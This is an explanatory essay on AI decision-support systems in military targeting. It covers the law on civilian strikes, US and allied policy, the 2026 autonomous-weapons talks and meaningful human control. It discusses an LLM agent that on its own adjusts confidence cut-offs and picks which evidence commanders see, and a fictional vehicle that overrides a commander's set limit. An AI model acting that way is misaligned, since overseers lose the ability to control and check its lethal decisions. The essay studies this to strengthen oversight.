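| Honestly thought so, but carelessly failed to check | Yes | Usually not |
| Saw a serious risk that it was civilian and attacked anyway | Yes | Depends on the court |
| Knew that it was civilian | Yes | Yes |

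The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, covers "intentionally directing attacks" against them. Article 32 of the statute allows a mistake of fact as a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The judges in the Galić case also accepted recklessness, but not negligence. The International Criminal Court has generally interpreted its own intent requirement more strictly.

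In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that they had not committed a war crime because they did not know it was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, and none faced criminal charges. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a member of an Islamic State group. The U.S. Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and nobody was punished. In both cases the American military was judging its own conduct, and a court might have decided differently.

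The United Nations mission's war-crime finding on Minab implies more than carelessness, though such a finding requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. If the Pentagon publishes its investigation, records of who had seen the analyst's note about changes at the site would be very important.

Under Article 91, a state that breaks the rules is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation. This responsibility does not depend on convicting anyone, so it is more promising than prosecution when a wrong estimate results from many small failures, such as an outdated record, a low cut-off and a short review. Each person involved may have been careless, or even acted reasonably, without intending to harm civilians, in which case a criminal court would have nobody to convict. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but software is not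 a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The main American policy on weapons and human judgement is still *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the revision of 25 January 2023 did not change the directive's core. The directive gives no measure, such as a minimum review time, for its "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

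Three senior Pentagon officials must approve certain weapon systems before formal development begins, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Two of those officials and a different third one must approve the systems again before forces use them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

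Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including remotely operated armed drones. It therefore applies to a drone that highlights targets for its pilot. But a program such as Maven, which recommends targets to staff in a headquarters, is not a weapon in the usual sense, so the directive's review process would probably not apply to it, even if its recommendations led to thousands of strikes.

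On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the memorandum also required the Pentagon to update the directive. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been publicly reported by early December.

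In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rushed update, asking how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). A Senate defence bill would put a requirement for human judgement into law, making it harder for a president to remove. However, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill does not detail what that judgement would involve.

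### Britain, Israel and the Political Declaration

Britain's policy, published in June 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits set in advance on how the system operates. Like the American wording, the policy allows the amount of human control to vary and doesn't require a person to approve each target.

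Israel appears to have published no equivalent directive. Its clearest public standard comes from the Supreme Court's December 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The court held that the army needs thoroughly verified information before attacking a civilian it believes is taking part in hostilities, and that it must verify carefully when in doubt. It also required an independent investigation after the attack. A 20-second check that a target is male, like the one an officer described being used in Gaza, would fall far short of the court's standard for verification if nobody had verified the target earlier. The Israeli military says that its analysts do verify each target independently.

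The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy explicitly covers decision-support systems. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to test systems for clearly defined purposes, train personnel to understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors, so its effect depends on whether each state puts these commitments into its own orders and budgets.

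### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In August 2026 the United Nations secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules. Russia, the United States and other states have opposed such rules, arguing that existing law is enough, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

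The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

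According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, most states began the week supporting talks on a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts. By 3:30 the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, and states eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

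Even a binding treaty from the talks on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered most decision-support systems, because a system that only recommends targets to an officer isn't an autonomous weapon. A treaty might still affect systems near the boundary. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to stop decision-support systems from feeding target profiles or recommendations directly into such weapons.

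Decision support is part of a separate UN General Assembly discussion on military AI. States and other groups held informal exchanges about it in Geneva in June 2026. Some campaigners want much stricter rules. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. They write for Article 36, an advocacy group named after the treaty's rule on weapon reviews. They also want to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for decisions about life and death. This limit would address the short reviews reported in Gaza, but it could be hard to enforce. An analyst may study a target for an hour using other intelligence and still be looking at it only because software put it at the top of a list.

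### Limits set by suppliers

In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions".

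The Pentagon's objection to letting a company set conditions has some merit, because a supplier can't easily know whether a particular use would be lawful or necessary. The argument for a contractual limit is that a contract allowing "any lawful use" adds no restrictions beyond the law, and no international rule specifically bans autonomous weapons or sets a minimum amount of human review. If the Pentagon loosened its own directive, a contractual limit might be one of the few remaining restrictions.

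A ban on fully autonomous weapons does little to protect human judgement when AI only recommends targets. Claude was reportedly part of Maven in the Iran war while Anthropic's limits on its use were in dispute, but recommending targets for a person to approve would not have broken those limits. To protect that judgement, a supplier would have to set conditions on the human review, such as a minimum time or a second source, and find out whether the military met them.

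OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon raises the same difficulty. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, lists "human responsibility for the use of force" among the company's main safety principles. But a source quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* said that OpenAI's monitoring software couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed the system's decision before a strike. Altman also reportedly told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions. A supplier could rely on such a promise only if the military kept records of each review and let someone outside the chain of command inspect them.

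## Does decision support preserve meaningful human control?

Most of these policies state that a person will be responsible for a strike. A military can formally comply while giving that person three minutes to decide, one option and a confidence score that nobody has explained. Such a strike would lack meaningful human control, a disputed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to decide on it and answer for it.

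### Where the term came from

The advocacy group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, during the debate over autonomous weapons. The principle was that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal operations and so remain morally responsible for them. The phrase became popular partly because it shifted attention from whether a person was in the loop to how much that person could do. Many states supported the idea without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

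Scholars also disagree about when the human decision has to happen. Some hold that a person must approve each attack shortly before it takes place. Others think commanders can keep enough control by planning carefully where and when to use a weapon, even if nobody approves the individual attack. Decision support appears to meet the first group's requirement because an authoriser approves every strike, but neither group thinks approval alone is enough.

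Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the main philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin with ways someone can be "in the loop" without being in control. The person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more, may lack information or options, or may misjudge what the system can do. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps cause a strike without controlling it.

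Their own two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the process behind the failure to help doesn't respond to reasons in the right way.

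### Tracking: would the decision change if the facts did?

Tracking requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with children at a target. The detection method must detect children if they are there and report that there are none if they are not. The commander's reasons for sparing children must then change what the system does.

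A correct result doesn't prove tracking. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The radar networks that Shaya tested had a similar fault, since they relied on the ground around a vehicle.

The table applies the test to the invented strike on the launcher beside the barn.

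| If this had been true | What would have had to happen to stop or delay the strike |
|---|---|
| The truck carried drainpipes | The software's score fell, or someone examined the load |
| A family had moved into the farmhouse | Someone corrected the estimate of two people |
| The crew had surrendered | Someone saw it and told the authoriser in time |
| The commander had ordered crews to spare all trucks during an evacuation | Someone entered the order in the software or told the authoriser |

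The score of 0.91 applies only to the first row. Even with a perfect classifier, the strike could be outside meaningful human control, because the other three facts could change without affecting the score. The reported failure at Minab resembles the second row. The site had become a school, but the record and the recommendation stayed the same.

An authorising officer improves tracking only by noticing something the software misses. Suppose the software detects civilians in 80% of the cases where they are present. If the officer also studies the live video and spots them in half of the remaining cases, together they detect civilians in 90% of cases. If the officer looks closely only after the software gives a warning, the figure stays at 80%.

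No arrangement will respond correctly every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to decide how reliable it must be. They also accept that control can serve bad ends. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, and it does what the commander wants, the attack can be under meaningful human control, which is part of why the commander is to blame. By the same reasoning, a strike that followed a limit of 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant might pass the tracking test, in which case the objection would be to the limit.

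### Tracing: does someone both understand and answer for it?

A drunk driver may be unable to react to a child in the road but is still responsible because they made an earlier choice to drink and drive. Tracing extends this idea to groups of people and machines. It requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

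The same person has to meet both parts. In an invented example, software often mistakes lorries for launchers in snow. An officer approves a strike on a lorry on a winter morning.

| Person | Knew about the problem with snow? | Expected to answer for the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who tested the software | Yes | No, because choosing targets is the army's job |
| The commander who set the cut-off | No | Only for the general policy |
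| The authoriser | No, and took 0.91 to mean a 91% chance | Yes |

Here nobody satisfies the tracing condition, although the authoriser formally approved the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of split as a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, treats avoiding such gaps as the purpose of the concept. The army could close this gap by teaching the authoriser about snow, or by requiring the commander to learn the software's limits before choosing a cut-off.

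Some of the checking that human control requires has to happen before the shift starts. An airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand, personally or through others, that the system will allow the right action in an emergency. An authoriser has a similar duty to ask how the software was tested and what it leaves out, and designers have a duty to make those questions answerable. If the supplier won't disclose the confidence cut-off, the authoriser can't do the necessary checking.

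On this account, a person's approval of each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. Humans might have more meaningful control over a carefully limited autonomous weapon than over a drone strike that someone approves without understanding the AI's confidence score.

### The case for decision support

People without software often fail to meet these conditions too. The crew of the Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude on their consoles, but the captain heard that it was descending. According to *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025), supporters of military AI expect it to make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law of war.

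The most direct benefit of decision support is better information. In Ramadi, operators mistook a child for a heavy object. Software that flagged the child would have improved tracking by giving them a reason to stop. But the way software presents information can also steer a decision, which psychologists call a framing effect. Wood and colleagues list this among the dangers of decision support. Officers might well respond differently to "a 90% chance of a launcher" and "a one in ten chance of a civilian lorry", even though both could describe the same estimate.

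Recorded reasons help with tracing. Software can store the image, the score, the cut-off and the rejected alternatives, while an analyst's hunch may leave nothing for investigators to examine. But a log records only what was on the screen, not what the officer thought about it. Someone also has to keep the log and be able to find it. After the strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command couldn't say whether AI had been involved.

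Software that makes targeting more accurate can still lead to more mistaken attacks if the number of strikes rises enough. If it cuts the share of wrong targets from 10% to 5% while strikes rise from 100 to 500, mistaken attacks rise from 10 to 25. Supporters could fairly answer that people working alone would have made 50 mistakes in 500 strikes, but that comparison holds only if the force would have carried out all 500 strikes without the software.

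Finally, decision support leaves a named person who can refuse a strike. Proponents of the systems used in Gaza make this point when they say that commanders remain accountable, according to a commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks. The commentary responds that "speed without understanding is not judgment". The power to refuse is still an advantage over a weapon that attacks unless someone intervenes, but only if the officer has a reason to refuse.

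### Quick approvals and earlier choices

The most common objection to decision support is that an officer who approves everything contributes only a signature and a short delay. Critics usually have in mind the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza. The best reply is that deference isn't inevitable, since Israeli personnel who tested a replica targeting system were warier of software than of human analysts. A short review can also be reasonable if analysts have already verified the target, so it is a mistake to judge control by the last step alone.

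Critics also object that other people make the important choices before the authoriser sees a target, including the training data, the categories, the cut-off, the ranking and the casualty limit. One reply is that, under tracing, control can lie with the people who made those choices. This is convincing where a known commander set the cut-off, understood what it would do and expects to answer for it, but much less so for a default value in a supplier's code that nobody at the headquarters has seen.

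### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled because its wings no longer produced enough lift. The right response was to push the nose down, but at one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning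 returned, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

American news coverage focused on the pilots' errors, which were real. But the manufacturer already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sense of what the other was doing. Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full and turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

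An authoriser could easily end up in this position. If the strike on the lorry in the snow became a scandal, investigators would find one officer's approval in the log long before they discovered the untested software and the hidden cut-off.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of seeing the malfunction.

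A defender of human authorisation could also reply that someone has to be responsible, and that officers who expected no blame would have less reason to check. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society. But it is difficult to match the blame to the power each person had. Past American strikes also suggest the opposite danger, that almost nobody bears serious consequences. Nobody faced criminal charges over the Kunduz hospital strike or the Kabul drone strike. An authoriser could be the most visible person involved without facing a penalty, while the people who made the earlier choices remain unknown.

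### Losing the ability to judge

The last objection is that decision support weakens the judgement it is meant to help. Zhou (2024), a legal adviser at the ICRC, warns in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* that how complex AI systems work makes it harder for people to exercise judgement in decisions about force. Human Rights Watch also argues that decision support can "degrade rather than augment" the judgement on which compliance with the law depends.

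Analysts who mainly confirm software's labels could lose practice, and the best evidence of how this might happen comes from aviation. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases and that their skills fade when they stop using them. The two junior pilots on Air France Flight 447 had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft.

Aviation also provides a counterargument, because automation has made air travel much safer overall. Some loss of skill may be worth accepting if the whole system makes fewer deadly mistakes. But airlines find out when an aircraft crashes, and investigators look for the cause. Armed forces may never learn that a strike hit the wrong people, so they have a much weaker basis for saying that the loss of skill was worth accepting. They could at least limit that loss by having analysts regularly work without the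 software.

### More lawful targets, less restraint

These objections all concern mistakes and responsibility for them. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another Israeli legal scholar, raise a separate concern that would remain even if every target were lawful.

The law of war doesn't require armed forces to attack every lawful target. They have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find enough targets. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. A commander could lawfully judge each attack proportionate, but if the attacks killed an average of 0.2 civilians each, attacking all 100 targets would kill 20 civilians and attacking all 18,250 would kill 3,650.

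In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if they might follow the law better than soldiers do, because they would systematically use force up to the legal limit. A person can decide not to kill someone whom the law permits them to kill, and Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom as part of human dignity. An officer who authorises strikes with decision support keeps that freedom, but one with 50 lawful targets to review in a day has little time to consider whether each attack is worth making.

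A long list could also help an army be more selective. If a commander needs only 100 strikes, choosing them from 18,250 candidates should make it easier to find those that endanger the fewest civilians. This benefit depends largely on whether a headquarters treats the list as options to choose from or as targets to work through.

Shereshevsky describes two possible ways to tighten the rule of proportionality for strikes that use decision support. Under the first, a strike would be presumed unlawful if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. The second would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that the stricter rules could encourage an enemy to place more of its fighters and equipment among civilians.

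Both limits would have practical problems too. A threshold for civilian harm applied before a strike would be only as reliable as the casualty estimate. Someone would also have to establish which strikes had used decision support. A state that kept no record of this could avoid the stricter rule by saying it didn't know whether a strike had used it.

Shereshevsky makes clear that his argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether, in a bitter urban war, states without these systems would cause much less destruction or would attack as widely as their human staff allowed. Earlier air campaigns show that people can produce very large numbers of targets without the current systems, but they don't show how many strikes the software adds.

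### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the aim should be "meaningful human command" rather than control. Close supervision slows a machine down and requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. Their proposal is based on mission command, a method that many Western armies already use with human subordinates. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the limits, then lets subordinates choose how to carry it out.

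The fictional example is a medical evacuation, not a strike. A commander asks an unmanned ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle option, a partly covered track, telling the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway, because the overall aim was to save the soldier while staying hidden, and the commander approves the change on learning of it.

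This is a sensible way to run an evacuation but harder to defend for a strike. The commander could still have recalled the vehicle once the link returned, whereas approval after a missile lands can't change anything. The limit was also easy to measure, since software can calculate a 7% delay. "Attack only if the men are still fighting" is much harder to write down as a limit, and a machine that relaxed it when the link failed would be making the most important decision itself.

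Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap because some chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a system. They would place accountability in the whole military unit and its established rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably answer that there can be a chain of command in which no one understands the machine. Meaningful human command could satisfy both of their conditions, but only if commanders know how the machine interprets their orders. The proposal calls for extensive joint training for this reason.

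### When software interprets the evidence

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It concerns AI agents built on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. An agent breaks a goal into steps, uses tools such as sensors and databases, remembers earlier results and continues until it determines that the goal is complete.

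Radar may detect a vehicle travelling at 45 mph while a camera detects one at 38 mph. Older software needs prewritten rules to tell whether these are the same vehicle. An AI agent can infer from context that they probably are, and show the commander a single track. It can also decide when to send another drone, when to ask a person and how much confidence is enough. If tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last time, the agent might accept a lower confidence score this time.

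That last ability could let an agent in effect move any of these cut-offs from one target to the next, without anyone having chosen the value it used. By contrast, the controller that Lowrance and colleagues designed follows rules that people can read, and a commander sets its risk tolerance.

Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must form part of the explanation of why a strike happened. Suppose a police officer gives a prosecutor evidence that a suspect owned the right type of gun and that someone similar was near the murder, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the suspect. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. If an AI agent selects the evidence for a strike, the authoriser is in the prosecutor's position, and the final approval is "little more than window-dressing".

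The paper considers three replies.

| Reply | Davidovic's answer |
|---|---|
| People exercise judgement when they design and test the agent | The agent later changes its plans and priorities, so the designers' intentions may not explain the result |
| People can supervise the agent as it works | It makes too many choices too quickly, so the supervisors would need another AI system to help them |
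| A person still approves the target | The person judges only the evidence that the agent has selected |

The third answer is strong but too general. A prosecutor can ask for the whole file, and an authoriser can sometimes look at live video that the agent didn't choose. Human intelligence staff also leave things out, and nobody concludes that their commanders exercise no judgement. The argument is strongest where the agent controls every source the officer can see.

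It is also uncertain how widely armed forces use such agents. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a command system from the American company Anduril, but finds no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends new kinds of testing, some fixed rules that a language model can't reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Davidovic also advises governments not to make human judgement the main safeguard where it can't have much effect, because this draws attention away from other protections.

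The two proposals agree that people can't supervise every step of fast, capable software, but they differ over what happens when a machine interprets a person's intentions. Hepworth and colleagues think this lets the commander's intent guide the machine where radio signals can't reach, while Davidovic thinks it is where the human loses control. The vehicle's 5% limit is a good test of the disagreement because the vehicle weighed what looked like a fixed rule against the commander's wider purpose. Doing so was helpful in the story, but it would have been alarming if the rule had been a limit on civilian deaths.

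### Tests that an observer could apply

Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, list four elements that definitions of meaningful human control tend to share: trained operators, the time and means to intervene, thorough testing, and a system of accountability. Finding all four in a manual would not show whether they work, so the following tests examine what people actually do.

| Test | Evidence of control | Evidence against it |
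|---|---|---|
| Time | Reviews last as long as trained officers need to find typical errors | Officers finish in a fraction of that time |
| Independent evidence | The officer consults a source that did not feed the recommendation | The officer compares the recommendation with its own source |
| A usable option to refuse | Refusing, waiting and asking for more are as easy as approving | Refusing needs a long report, or silence counts as approval |
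| Refusals that change outcomes | The strike stops until someone finds new evidence | Staff send the same target to another officer |

An army can measure how long officers need to check a recommendation by giving them recommendations with known errors and no deadline. If most of them need four minutes to find the errors, a median review of 40 seconds in a real operation is probably too short, unless other people have already made the checks.

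An officer's formal power to refuse a strike does much less to prevent it if staff can take the unchanged case to another officer. Suppose each officer who sees a particular wrong target has a 50% chance of refusing it. If one refusal blocks the strike, the chance that it goes ahead is 50%. If staff can show the same case to up to three officers in turn, and the officers decide independently, the chance that one of them approves it is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%.

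Some decisions, such as a Patriot crew's response to an apparent missile, will fail these tests even in a well-run force. Firing may still be right, but most of the control has to come from earlier decisions, such as where to place the battery, which aircraft routes to protect and when to allow automatic fire.

The override rate, or refusal rate, can't replace these tests, even if every refusal is correct. A low rate could mean that officers miss most errors, or that the software and the analysts leave them few to catch. In this invented comparison, officers at both headquarters refuse only wrong targets.

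| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong targets approved | 0 | 180 |

Inspectors could tell the two headquarters apart by secretly adding 50 wrong recommendations of the usual kind to each queue and cancelling any approved ones before anyone could act on them. Officers at A should refuse nearly all 50, and officers at B about five.
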